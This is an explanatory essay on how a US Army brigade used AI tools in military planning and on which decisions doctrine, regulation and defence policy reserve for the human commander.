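# Which Command Decisions Stay With the Commander When AI Supports Military Planning

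## How an Army staff plans, and what AI tools did in one brigade

Each US Army battalion (several hundred soldiers), brigade (a few thousand) and division (the level above a brigade) has a commander. This officer has the authority to direct the unit and is responsible for what it does or fails to do. The staff is the group of officers and soldiers who work for the commander in the headquarters, where planning is done. It is divided into sections by subject, such as personnel, intelligence, operations and supply, and an executive officer runs its daily work. Staff officers gather information, calculate, draft and recommend. They do not command the units below them, and when they pass on instructions, they do so in the commander's name.

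The staff's main product is the operation order, which tells subordinate units what to do. In the US Army it has five paragraphs in a set sequence (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal), with annexes on subjects such as intelligence. Once someone with the authority to issue the order does so, it binds the units that receive it. Each of those units must then make its own plan, so a headquarters usually sends a shorter warning order first to let them start early.

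Much of this work is writing under a deadline, which large language models, AI systems that generate text, are good at. Army staffs now use them to go through long orders, pull out tasks and draft documents. Some decisions in the same work still belong to the commander. Army doctrine distinguished the commander's work from the staff's well before these tools existed. The U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012) covers the operations process, the cycle of planning, preparing, executing and assessing an operation. It says the commander drives that process and the staff helps the commander understand the situation, make decisions and carry them out.

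Members of one brigade have described in some detail how its staff planned with AI. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie served on the staff of the 3rd Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division, during its rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force known as Geronimo. They wrote about the rotation in 2026 for West Point's Modern War Institute. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave a second account that June, when he spoke to reporters about an April rotation, evidently the same one. Wright (2026) published the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

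Bell's staff had spent about a year preparing. Each section built its own "bot" on a large language model, using Army, joint and divisional doctrine and the brigade's own formats and procedures. Bell described this as training the models, but DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026) says the staff fed doctrine into them, which is probably closer to what a brigade can do by itself.

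### The seven steps

The Army uses the military decision-making process, or MDMP, to turn a mission into an order. It has seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval, and orders production. A course of action is one complete option for accomplishing the mission.

A chart in the U.S. Army's May 1997 field manual FM 101-5, *Staff Organization and Operations*, sets the commander's own acts beside the steps of the planning process. The ten acts fall in only four of the seven steps. The process is now in a different manual, FM 5-0, which has a 2024 edition. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación* includes an overview of the process from that edition, and the sequence still has seven steps, from receipt of mission to orders production. Because the list of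 the commander's acts dates from 1997, it is good evidence of a long-standing division of labour but weaker evidence of the wording now in force.

Receipt of mission starts when an order arrives from the headquarters above, which for a brigade is the division. The staff gathers the order, maps and any existing estimates, and works out with the commander how much time is available. The commander's only act in this step is to issue initial guidance on how to divide the time, whether to run the full process or shorten it, and what reconnaissance to send out immediately. The step ends with a warning order to the units below. In 1997, that order had to include at least the type of operation, its general location, an initial timeline, and any movement or reconnaissance that had to begin.

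The captains' brigade used AI in five ways, the first of them at this point. The staff gave a tool the division's order and supporting documents, and it extracted the tasks, the limits on the brigade's freedom of action, the command relationships and the deadlines. An order states some tasks directly (specified tasks) and leaves the unit to infer others (implied tasks). For example, an order to attack beyond a river means that somebody must first get the brigade across it. Staff officers still had to interpret and check the result, but Lajeunesse and colleagues found the raw extraction faster and less prone to error than scanning by eye. The battalions had a complete warning order within an hour of the division's order arriving. Bell's figure is under half an hour. The two figures need not conflict, because a warning order can be anything from the four items above to a fairly full set of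 tasks, and the captains stress that a battalion could act on theirs.

In mission analysis, the headquarters works out what its problem is. The 1997 manual breaks this into seventeen steps. The staff studies the enemy and the ground, lists the tasks and resources, separates facts from assumptions, makes a first assessment of risk, rewrites the mission in the unit's own terms and briefs the commander on all of it. According to the U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk*, three products of mission analysis are the same list of risks in different formats: the initial risk estimate, the problem statement and the criteria for later judging the options. If the staff misses a risk here, it will therefore probably miss it again when it compares the options.

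Four of the commander's ten acts fall in this step. The commander approves the restated mission, states the intent (the purpose of the operation and the conditions that count as success), approves the list of information critical to the decisions ahead, and gives the staff guidance for developing options. The 1997 manual also requires the commander to do a separate, personal mission analysis, as a frame of reference for assessing the staff's. This analysis is the only part of the step that gives the commander a view of the problem independent of the briefing, and it matters more if software has drafted part of the briefing.

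The brigade also used a separate tool to turn the documents into structured drafts of the mission analysis. Staff officers still decided which tasks were essential, which assumptions held and how serious the risks were. They now started from a draft, and the operations officer went into the briefing with a working product instead of a folder of marked-up notes. Bell rated AI "extremely helpful" for mission analysis but ruled it out for the commander's intent, which he called his own responsibility.

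The 1997 chart shows no action by the commander in the next three steps. In course of action development, the staff produces a written statement and a sketch of each option. In course of action analysis, better known as the war game, officers play each option through move by move against the enemy's likely actions. This produces a proposed grouping of forces and the tasks for each subordinate unit. In course of action comparison, the staff uses a decision matrix to compare the options against the criteria, then briefs the commander.

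Under the manual, the commander can conduct any phase alone or with the staff, even one where the chart has an empty space, and is expected to be more personally involved when time is short or the staff is inexperienced. In the captains' brigade, the plans officer built the options by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer beside him. The reason Bell gave for not using an AI tool to generate them was that language models handle three-dimensional space poorly.

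AI helped test the options once people had developed them. Bell's staff used it to "red team" the chosen concept, which means looking for its weaknesses as an opponent would. The executive officer also had a tool write pointed questions and took them into the meeting where the staff synchronises the plan. The questions included where the brigade was most vulnerable while one unit passed through another's positions, and what would happen to the artillery plan if the main effort, the unit with first call on resources, got through the obstacles half an hour early. The staff had to find the answers. The captains list this use last of five and consider it the most underappreciated. Neither they nor Bell report using AI to compare the options, even though one might expect scoring options against criteria to be among the first tasks a staff hands over.

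Course of action approval belongs to the commander. The 1997 chart lists four acts for the commander at this step: approving a course of action, refining the intent in light of it, specifying the type of order the staff will write, and specifying the type of rehearsal the units will hold. In orders production, the staff turns the approved concept into the full order, and the commander approves it, which is the tenth and last of the commander's acts. The U.S. Army's *Planning* describes the staff's job as expanding a one-page sketch into a complete order in the time allotted, and notes that gaps are harder to repair the later they are found. A commander can easily fix a gap at the briefing, but it may be too late to fix it in the middle of the operation.

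The brigade made its two heaviest uses of AI in this stretch. In the twelfth hour of planning a defence, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through the whole operation for twenty minutes while a transcription tool recorded what was said. He covered, in order, terrain, routes, the lines on the map that would mark the operation's phases, objectives, transitions, and the branches the plan might take. The intelligence and fire support officers added details as he spoke. Thirty minutes after he finished, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade operation order in the correct format.

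The captains call this "voice-to-doctrine translation" and rate it the most consequential of the five. They argue that tactical thinking happens in speech, with corrections along the way, and that in an ordinary headquarters someone has to note it down, interpret it and rewrite it as formal prose, losing some of the commander's meaning at every stage. They say the AI invented no part of the concept, and the sequence of events supports them, since the concept was spoken aloud before it was drafted. But a draft can still alter a plan by getting a detail wrong, and the section chiefs caught errors of that kind in AI output during the rotation.

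The remaining use was more routine and may have saved as much labour. Every change to a plan requires updates to the timeline, the task lists, the rehearsal materials and the synchronisation matrix, a table of which unit does what and when. Staffs working by hand spend a great deal of effort keeping these documents consistent. In the brigade, an AI tool drafted warning orders, paragraphs of the main order, timelines and first versions of the matrix, so the officers could spend more time judging whether the plan was any good.

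In four of the ten acts on the 1997 chart, the commander approves something the staff has written: the restated mission, the critical information list, the course of action and the order. AI helped prepare the material for at least two of these, the mission and the order.

### Twenty-three hours

The brigade produced three complete operation orders during the rotation, each in roughly twenty-three hours. Whether that is fast depends on how much time was available before each operation. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use no more than a third of that time and leave the rest for its subordinate units to plan and prepare.

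The rule allows the brigade at most a third of the time between receiving the mission and starting the operation. Twenty-three hours of brigade planning therefore satisfies the rule only if the total is at least 69 hours. With 69 hours, the battalions get 46. A battalion that follows the same rule uses a little over 15 of those and leaves its companies about 31, and a company that does the same leaves its platoons about 20. If the total were 48 hours, the brigade's share would be 16, and taking 23 to produce the order would break the rule regardless of the software used.

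Lajeunesse and colleagues state that all three orders complied, but they do not give the hours available for any of them. Bell's account allows a rough check of one. He said brigades at Fort Polk normally publish their defence order at about the time the opposing force sends out its reconnaissance, which leaves the battalions struggling to plan and dig in at once. His brigade finished its order 72 hours before that point. (Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) takes the 72 hours to refer to the battalions' orders, but in the transcript Bell is contrasting his brigade's order with those of other brigades.) If that order also took twenty-three hours, the brigade had about 95 hours between receiving the division's order and the start of enemy reconnaissance, and it used about 24 per cent of that time, which is less than a third.

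According to Bell, the battalions used the time to plan in full, put in every obstacle they had planned, rehearse, and then add more obstacles. The defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots.

The captains' timings also show that the machine's own work took up little of the cycle. The spoken walkthrough came in the twelfth hour, so a draft order existed by about the thirteenth. If the defence was typical of the three, the finished order came ten hours later. The article does not break those ten hours down, but they must have included checking, correcting and approving the draft. The twenty-three hours also had to include war-gaming, which took Bell's staff a little over four hours on average. A much faster model would have cut at most another half-hour from the drafting. Most of the remaining time went to people thinking, arguing and checking. The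 captains would say that was the purpose, since they argue that the tools' main benefit was "cognitive time".

### How good the evidence is

All of this evidence comes from the brigade itself. The three captains took part in the planning they describe, and one of them was the brigade's innovation officer. Bell was speaking about his own unit at an event that Army public affairs arranged, and the trade press reports rely on the same remarks. Nobody outside the headquarters measured anything, though the accounts are candid in places, particularly about errors.

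The rotation also had no second staff planning from the same division order without the tools for comparison, and neither account includes timings for this brigade from before it adopted them. The captains write that they planned significantly faster than most brigade staffs do at a training centre. They are well placed to judge, but they give no figures for the other brigades.

Practice could explain part of the speed. Kuczynski (2023), introducing an Army planning handbook in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reported that commanders and staffs consistently do better at the training centres when they have drilled the process beforehand. Bell's staff had spent a year rebuilding its planning around the new tools, which must have given it a lot of planning practice. A staff that rehearsed as hard without AI might have closed some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

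The closest thing to a controlled test is a classroom experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, described in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026). It covered only mission analysis, the second of the seven steps. Fourteen students did the analysis in the usual way, while two others built AI agents on Vantage, Palantir's data platform. One agent acted as the intelligence section, another covered the remaining functions, and a third combined their work. The pair later added a fourth to assemble the briefing. The fourteen students took about five hours (the article's own breakdown adds up to five and a half), and the pair took two, including one hour setting up the agents. That is roughly 70 staff-hours against 4.

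Weist and Kepley, however, rated the AI briefing as only 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent if they left out the slides that depended on visuals. The agents could describe an obstacle map in words but could not draw it, and the intelligence portion scored only 30 per cent when graphics counted. But the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students' own. Some elements, including risk assessments, were missing, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. Leaving out the risks is a serious omission because planners later use them to compare options.

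This was one trial with one team on each side, and the article does not explain who did the rating or how. The trial makes it more believable that AI speeds up the text-heavy part of mission analysis by a large factor. The rotation at Fort Polk is still nearly the only evidence on whether AI enables a brigade to write a sound order in twenty-three hours.

### What the brigade did not use AI for

The captains list five things the staff did not use AI for: determining the commander's intent, selecting the decisive operation, authorising fires, accepting risk, and signing orders. In the Army's 2019 doctrine, the decisive operation is the part of an operation that directly accomplishes the mission. Fires are attacks by artillery, missiles and similar weapons. Accepting risk means deciding to go ahead despite the danger that remains after precautions.

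Lajeunesse and colleagues call these functions "nondelegable to machines". The claim rules out only machines, since a commander can pass some decisions to another officer. They base it on command responsibility, which they say is what an officer receives a commission for, and not on any regulatory prohibition. The list is therefore a statement of principle by three captains, along with a record of what one brigade did. It doesn't settle whether law and doctrine support the five items, and they may support some but not others.

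The list also differs in part from the 1997 chart. Intent and the approval of orders appear on both. Selecting the decisive operation is close to the chart's approval of a course of action, but it is only one choice within that course of action. Accepting risk is not among the chart's ten acts. Authorising fires is largely a decision made during the fight, so it fits a little awkwardly in an account of planning.

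The captains state their limit on AI authorship inconsistently. In the body of the article it is absolute, but their recommendations tell brigades to prohibit AI authorship of the intent, the decisive operation or any product that needs an approving authority "without explicit human validation". Read literally, that would let a tool write the commander's intent as long as a person checked it afterwards. The captains may not have meant this, but a headquarters that copied the sentence into its standing procedures, as they advise, would adopt a much weaker rule than the one they say they followed.

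The captains' best use case, having an AI tool draft an operation order, comes close to the same problem. An operation order contains the commander's intent. If the draft included that paragraph, the software chose some of its words, even though the commander had determined what it was to say. The captains would presumably answer that formatting a thought is different from having it, and for most of an order that seems right. The argument is weakest for the intent, which is a few sentences long and depends heavily on its wording.

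### How widely such tools are in use

Other Army units have tried AI too. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command-and-control exercises for several years, in partnership with private companies, and that its effect on how people think and decide remains unexplored. Some units have used AI in ways the captains might not like. The 2nd Cavalry Regiment built an AI persona of its commander, Colonel Neal, whose call sign is Dragoon 6. Staff officers consult the persona, called D6.1, when he is not there. *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, an account from inside the regiment published by From the Green Notebook, presents it as a way to reach his reasoning and intent at any hour.

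Larger programmes are putting AI into the systems that headquarters run on. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control is meant to replace separate command-post systems with shared data and a common set of applications, including AI tools. The 4th Infantry Division began working with a prototype in 2025. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the command responsible for the alliance's military operations. The system combines intelligence and other data and supports planning and targeting.

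Buying a system does not show that a staff plans with it every day, let alone that it would keep working in a war. The Fort Polk tools ran on an unclassified network with a good connection and no enemy trying to cut it. The captains doubt that all the tools could move to a classified, contested network, and they advise brigades to keep rehearsing the planning process without them.

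## What a commander can and cannot delegate

The three captains from the 101st Airborne justify their limits on AI by appealing to command responsibility. Chapter 2 of the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) sets out the doctrine behind that idea. Commanders may delegate authority to subordinates, including their own staff, to decide and act in the commander's name within a specified area, but the commander stays accountable to higher commanders for the mission, the soldiers' lives and the Army's resources.

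A commander can delegate authority by word of mouth, in an order or in the unit's standing procedures. That authority can cover a technical speciality, an area or a particular kind of action, with or without a time limit. Suppose a brigade commander lets the supply officer move fuel between battalions without asking first. If the supply officer sends fuel to the wrong battalion and an attack stalls, the supply officer answers to the commander for the fuel, but the commander still has to answer to the division for the stalled attack.

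ADP 6-0 lets commanders judge how much authority to delegate, based on how much they trust a subordinate's competence and experience. It also quotes a warning from the German army's 1930s field regulations that a commander must not surrender "those decisions for which he alone is responsible". The warning alone does little to identify those decisions, because under the U.S. Army's rule the commander is responsible for everything the unit does.

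The captains' argument has the same difficulty. A commander is as responsible for fuel as for the choice of where to attack, yet nobody thinks the commander must personally decide both. Responsibility alone therefore cannot explain why decisions about intent, risk and the rest must stay with the commander.

Handing a decision to software differs from handing it to an officer because of how responsibility, authority and accountability are related. Swain and Pierce (2017) explain the relationship in *The Officer at Work*, a chapter of a handbook for US officers. Someone responsible for a duty must have the authority and ability to carry it out, and the usual sign of responsibility is that a sanction follows failure. Accountability means accepting those consequences. Where authority and accountability are both missing, Swain and Pierce find it hard to see how anyone can be responsible.

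In the fuel example, delegation added a second accountable person. If the commander had let an AI tool move the fuel, the commander would still answer to the division, but the tool could not be held accountable because nobody can reprimand it, relieve it of its post or court-martial it. The soldier who set it up might bear some blame, but only for the setup. Letting the tool move the fuel would therefore be closer to using a piece of equipment and answering for what it does than to delegation as ADP 6-0 uses the term.

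### Three meanings of "nondelegable"

The captains call five functions "nondelegable to machines". The word "nondelegable" can refer to at least three different limits.

A decision may be personal to the commander, meaning that no deputy or tool can make it. The 1997 staff manual has commanders do a separate mission analysis themselves, which is close to a personal decision because the analysis would be worthless if someone else did it.

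Another kind of decision must be made by a person. The commander may delegate it to another officer, who then becomes answerable for it, but not to software. This is what the captains' phrase literally means.

Under the remaining limit, staff officers or software may do all the preparation, but the result has no force until the commander approves it. The restated mission falls under this limit on the 1997 chart.

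The difference matters when a plan needs to change while the commander is asleep. If the commander must make the decision personally, someone has to wake them and explain the problem from the start. If the decision is reserved to people, a deputy with the right authority can make it. If it needs only the commander's approval, the staff and its tools can finish the work before anyone wakes the commander for a yes or no.

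Approving a plan is the easiest of these duties to perform without thinking. ADP 6-0 partly guards against this by telling commanders that they cannot simply approve staff products prepared without their input.

The captains' article for the Modern War Institute shifts between these limits without distinguishing them. In one passage the commander "owns" the conceptual work, which sounds as if the commander must do it personally. The human validation the captains ask of other brigades is an even weaker requirement than the commander's approval, because any qualified person could provide it.

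The next four sections apply these classes to the commander's decisions on intent, the course of action with its decisive operation, the acceptance of risk, and the approval of orders. Some decisions fall into more than one class, because the commander may have to settle the substance personally while somebody else writes it down.

### "Actions only human beings can perform"

ADP 6-0 appeared in July 2019, before language models could draft a usable order, but it makes two broader claims about command that are relevant to AI.

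Command is personal. The Army gives authority to command to an individual, never to an institution or a group, and that individual alone bears the responsibility. ADP 6-0 illustrates this with an example from the Korean War. General Walton Walker, who commanded the Eighth Army, died in a jeep accident on 23 December 1950 while his army was in retreat. The Army's Chief of Staff telephoned Matthew Ridgway in Virginia and told him to take over. Ridgway wrote in his memoir that he planned to report to General MacArthur, hear the staff's appraisal, then visit every commander in his battle area and look each one in the face to judge how firm he was. He would make "the big decision whether to stand and hold, or to attack" only after that.

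The other claim is that command is more an art than a science because it needs judgment and "depends on actions only human beings can perform". ADP 6-0 doesn't list these actions, but the surrounding chapter suggests what they are. The science of war covers what people can reduce to numbers and tables, such as movement rates, fuel consumption and the effects of weapons. The art covers leadership, complexity and uncertainty about the enemy. It draws on tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and struggle to write down, and which ADP 6-0 calls "the purview of individuals, not technology". It also depends on the commander being present to be seen, share danger and hardship, and sense a unit's condition face to face.

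Some of these reasons for limiting AI are stronger than others. No software can share hardship with soldiers, however capable it becomes, and Ridgway's tour of his commanders would have meant little if he had not been the man about to order them to hold. But that argument is about leading people, and it has less force when the question is which of two plans is better. ADP 6-0 describes intuitive decisions as normally involving pattern recognition, which software can now do too.

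The division between art and science also fits poorly with how the tools performed at Fort Polk. The captains found time-distance calculations in the AI output that were wrong by thirty to sixty minutes, though working out how long a column takes to reach a river is about as close to pure science as planning gets. The same kind of tool turned speech into a workable draft order. A staff that delegated only the "science" to the AI would have given it some of the work it did worst.

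The phrase could also mean that only a human has the standing to do certain things, such as hold rank or answer for an order. Because that claim is about status, it would not depend on how good the software is, and it has to rest on the rules on who may command.

### Who may hold command

Those rules are in the U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025), regulation AR 600-20. Soldiers have less freedom to depart from a regulation than from doctrine, which guides their judgment. Those who violate the punitive parts of AR 600-20 can face discipline under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the armed forces' criminal law.

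AR 600-20 defines a commander as a commissioned or warrant officer whose grade and assignment give them primary command authority over a unit or area. (Warrant officers are mostly technical specialists who rank below commissioned officers.) The President is the only civilian who may exercise command.

The rules differ on which ranks qualify. Swain and Pierce point out that the military justice code defines "commanding officer" to include only commissioned officers, while the Marine Corps Manual allows warrant officers and noncommissioned officers, such as sergeants, to command some Marine activities. They also include the Secretary of Defense, whom a 1986 law placed in the chain of command, in the civilian exception. But all the rules require a commander to be a human being and, below those civilian leaders, a member of the armed forces who holds a rank.

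The same is true when a unit loses its commander. Under AR 600-20, the senior regularly assigned soldier assumes command if the commander dies, falls ill, retires or is absent, and the regulation also covers units whose officers are all absent or disabled. This limits experiments like the 2nd Cavalry Regiment's AI persona of Colonel Neal. If Neal cannot command, the regiment passes to another soldier, however good the persona's answers are.

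AR 600-20 excludes a machine from command at least as firmly as it excludes a civilian, even if the drafters of its definition of command weren't thinking about software. So when the captains write that their five functions are nondelegable "not because of regulatory prohibition", they are wrong about command as a whole.

The captains' argument is stronger for the five functions. These are acts that a commander performs, and a definition of who counts as a commander does not settle how much of the thinking behind each act must be the commander's own. A colonel could ask a language model which of three options to choose and announce its answer as the decision. That colonel may have commanded badly but would still have been in command under AR 600-20's definition, which ensures that an eligible person holds the authority but not that this person has thought about the decision.

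### The rule for contractors

US law already requires officials to make certain public decisions themselves, although lawmakers wrote the rule to limit contracting to private companies. Federal agencies may not hire contractors to perform "inherently governmental" functions, which Congress defined in 1998 as those so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. In 2011, the White House's procurement policy office issued guidance that lists the command of military forces as an example.

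The Army's own regulation, AR 600-20, is even stricter. It allows the Army to put one of its civilian employees in general supervision of an installation, such as Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, but that employee may not exercise command.

Neither rule depends on skill. A retired general who works for a contractor may plan better than anyone on a brigade staff but still cannot command the brigade. So a limit on AI could also rest on status, in which case better software would not weaken it.

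The 2011 guidance also reserves for officials any discretion that commits the government to one course of action when others were available, unless existing orders already limit the choice and officials keep meaningful oversight of it. This test suits staff work rather well. Extracting tasks from a division's order counts as support, while choosing the brigade's course of action is a decision for an official. Drafting falls somewhere in between. The guidance tells agencies to watch contractors whose support comes very close to such a decision, in case they begin to make it themselves.

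The comparison with contractors has a limit, because a contractor is a legal person separate from the government. When a captain uses a language model to draft an order, the captain is still doing the government's work, so the contractor rule does not apply to the model. It might apply if a company ran the planning service and its employees made the choices. But the law keeps contractors out of command even though courts can hold them liable for what they do. Since courts cannot hold software liable, it is hard to see why software should have a better claim to command.

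### What defence policy requires of AI

Under five ethical principles that the Defense Department adopted in February 2020, its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel use appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use. The principles apply both in and out of combat, so they cover a tool that drafts a brigade's order. The captains cite them when they insist that staffs check what AI produces. But the principles set standards for tools and their users and do not reserve any planning decision for a commander.

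The best-known American rule on human control is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 revision as the latest in March 2026. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders and operators who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

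The directive regulates autonomy rather than AI, and a defence official told Garamone that some autonomous weapons will contain no AI. Most planning tools, such as a language model that summarises a division's order, are AI but not part of any weapon, so the directive does not cover them.

The line is less clear for software that connects sensors to guns. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require the department to change its definitions. Under those definitions, a tool that matches artillery to targets might fall under the directive even during planning, though a tool for mission analysis almost certainly would not.

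The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is the newest policy and is much broader. It applies to AI throughout the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, including planning tools. It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which leaves no place for an AI model. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as preserving clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command.

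The memorandum's text supports less than that summary suggests. Its accountability section makes commanders "responsible and accountable" for a specific set of obligations: no censorship, no ideological bias, no unlawful surveillance, and respect for civil liberties and privacy. It does not mention the commander's intent or the choice of a course of action. Some of the memorandum's provisions on who controls military AI concern suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

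Otherwise, the memorandum is mostly about faster adoption. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available without delay. The systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor and correct a system's operation, which is useful in a planning tool but does not settle who should choose the plan. The memorandum does not name the 2020 principles, but it requires agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with it, so the principles may not survive in their present form.

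Trump also gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The instruction refers to AI systems that respect the chain of command, and not only to weapons, so the updated directive could be wider. A rule about planning would fit more naturally in the general policy on governing AI in national security systems, which was due at the same time.

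Congress may add a law on human control of AI and autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The committee adopted the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which had never had a clear definition, and tried to specify what it requires. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The system would also have to record how it selected targets. Commanders and operators would keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". These requirements all concern the use of force, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

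One provision would keep a specific decision with people by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomy in deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. However, the committee left out a ban on using AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Under the draft, software could therefore help prepare a decision to use a nuclear weapon but could not make it. The draft has no equivalent provision for a brigade commander choosing where to attack. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for robust guardrails in the final bill, citing safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

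Britain's general rule covers planning more plainly, because the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence and not only to weapons. It builds on five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The responsibility principle calls for clear human responsibility for an AI system's outcomes and for defined means of human control throughout its life. A British headquarters using an AI drafting tool would therefore have to know who is responsible for it. But like the American principles, this one covers responsibility for the system and does not specify which decisions belong to the commander.

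### What Army doctrine leaves out

Defence policy has no such list, so the captains turn to planning doctrine. ADP 5-0 draws a line between the commander's work and the staff's, and they write that the proper place for AI in a command post "tracks that line exactly". As they read it, the commander frames the problem, decides the end state, operational approach and decisive operation, and accepts risk. The staff handles the estimates, synchronisation, comparison of options and writing, and AI may help with that work.

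What the captains call the doctrinal boundary for AI is their own application of a rule about officers. They note that Major Michael Zequeira and Colonel Jason Adler have argued much the same in *Military Review*. The Lightning Press' *ADP 5-0, The Operations Process*, a military handbook publisher's summary of the 2019 edition of ADP 5-0, does not mention AI. The captains also say that FM 5-0, the manual on planning and orders, "will eventually require a chapter on AI-enabled staff processes", which implies that it has no such chapter now, though it may mention AI in passing. They cite nothing about AI from FM 6-0, the manual on staff organisation.

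The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, which writes the manuals, has a rule about AI, but it is for the directorate's own authors. Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, reports that they use language models to find historical examples and suggest text. The director, Richard Creed, says that people will review every line a model produces. The review is warranted, since in one case a model based a test question on an outdated manual, and the mistake was caught only because the person preparing the test was an expert. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, advises colleagues to treat the tool like "a resourceful and motivated young officer".

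The captains' phrase "artificial staff support" also likens AI to a staff officer. Treating AI that way is good practical advice, since a sensible commander would check a new lieutenant's arithmetic too. But the comparison is incomplete as a basis for limiting what AI may decide, because ADP 6-0 lets commanders delegate authority to their staff. If an AI tool were just another staff officer, a commander could authorise it to make decisions in the commander's name, which the captains want to rule out. They also need the premise that only a person can receive delegated authority. ADP 6-0 seems to assume this when it describes subordinates who earn trust through competence and experience, and the rules on eligibility support it for command itself. However, the captains cite no doctrine that states it for authority within a staff.

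The brigade did not exactly follow the line between the commander's work and the staff's either. The 1997 chart assigns developing courses of action to the staff, so if AI could do whatever the staff does, the plans officer could have asked it for options. The captains kept AI out of this step because this is where a headquarters decides what is decisive, where to mass its combat power and what the reserve will do. That is a reasonable ground, but it is based on what the work involves rather than whose job it is.

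## Setting the commander's intent

Of the five functions that the captains reserve for people, setting the commander's intent has the most direct support in doctrine. In ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army tells commanders to prepare their intent personally and, when possible, to deliver it face to face. The manual introduces the subject with a passage from Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War. Slim left his operation orders during the war to others who could write them better, but he drafted one part himself, the statement of his intention, which he thought should "be worded by the commander, himself".

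How much it matters if an AI tool drafts this paragraph depends on what the paragraph is for.

### Purpose, key tasks and end state

The Army takes its definition of commander's intent from joint doctrine, which all the US services share. The intent is a "clear and concise expression" of an operation's purpose and the military end state the commander wants. It should let subordinates achieve the commander's aims without further orders, even if events depart from the plan. Commanders choose the format, but anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, since soldiers two levels down, such as those in a brigade's companies, should be able to remember it.

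An Army commander's intent may include a purpose, key tasks and an end state. The purpose is broader than the "why" in the unit's mission statement because it connects the operation to what the higher commander is trying to do. If a brigade's mission is to seize a crossing so that the division can get over a river, the broader purpose might be to reach the enemy's supply road before reinforcements arrive. Key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as control a certain hill, rather than assignments for a particular unit. The commander gives the purpose of each task so that a subordinate who cannot do it may find another way to achieve that purpose. The end state describes where the unit should stand in relation to the enemy, the ground and the civilian population when the operation is over.

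*Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic doctrine, has a simpler scheme in which every mission consists of a task and an intent, which is the reason for the task. Its example is an order to control a bridge to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river. If the enemy finds a ford a mile upstream, a unit that knows the intent will go there instead of staying at the bridge, as its task alone would require.

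Marine doctrine once defined intent as "the commander's personal expression of the purpose of the operation", according to the planning manual quoted in *Commander's Intent* (2001), a Marine Corps Association article. The current edition of the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* instead uses the joint definition, which defines intent by its content and function. An accurate statement of what the commander wants would satisfy that definition whoever wrote it. The requirement that the commander do the writing now depends on the Army's separate instruction to prepare the intent personally.

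The services have also changed their views on the parts of a commander's intent. *Commander's Intent Defined* (Ettore, 1993) reported a Marine definition that required the end state and made the purpose optional, whereas the current Marine manual treats the purpose as lasting and the end state as something that may change. When the U.S. Marine Corps replaced its planning manual of 2000, it also separated intent from "method", which it classed as guidance that may be temporary. A text from the Center for Army Lessons Learned mentions similar disputes in the Army and sets a practical test, which is whether subordinates one and two levels down know what the unit must accomplish, why, and what the battlefield should look like at the end.

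The commander states the intent early, during mission analysis, and refines it when approving a course of action. The Marines also expect the commander to revise it as understanding of the problem grows. *Planning*, the U.S. Army article on avoidable mistakes in the process, advises commanders to keep refining the intent but adds, "Not all commanders do this." Because the intent can change, a headquarters may hold two or three versions of it, and a tool drafting from its files could use an old one.

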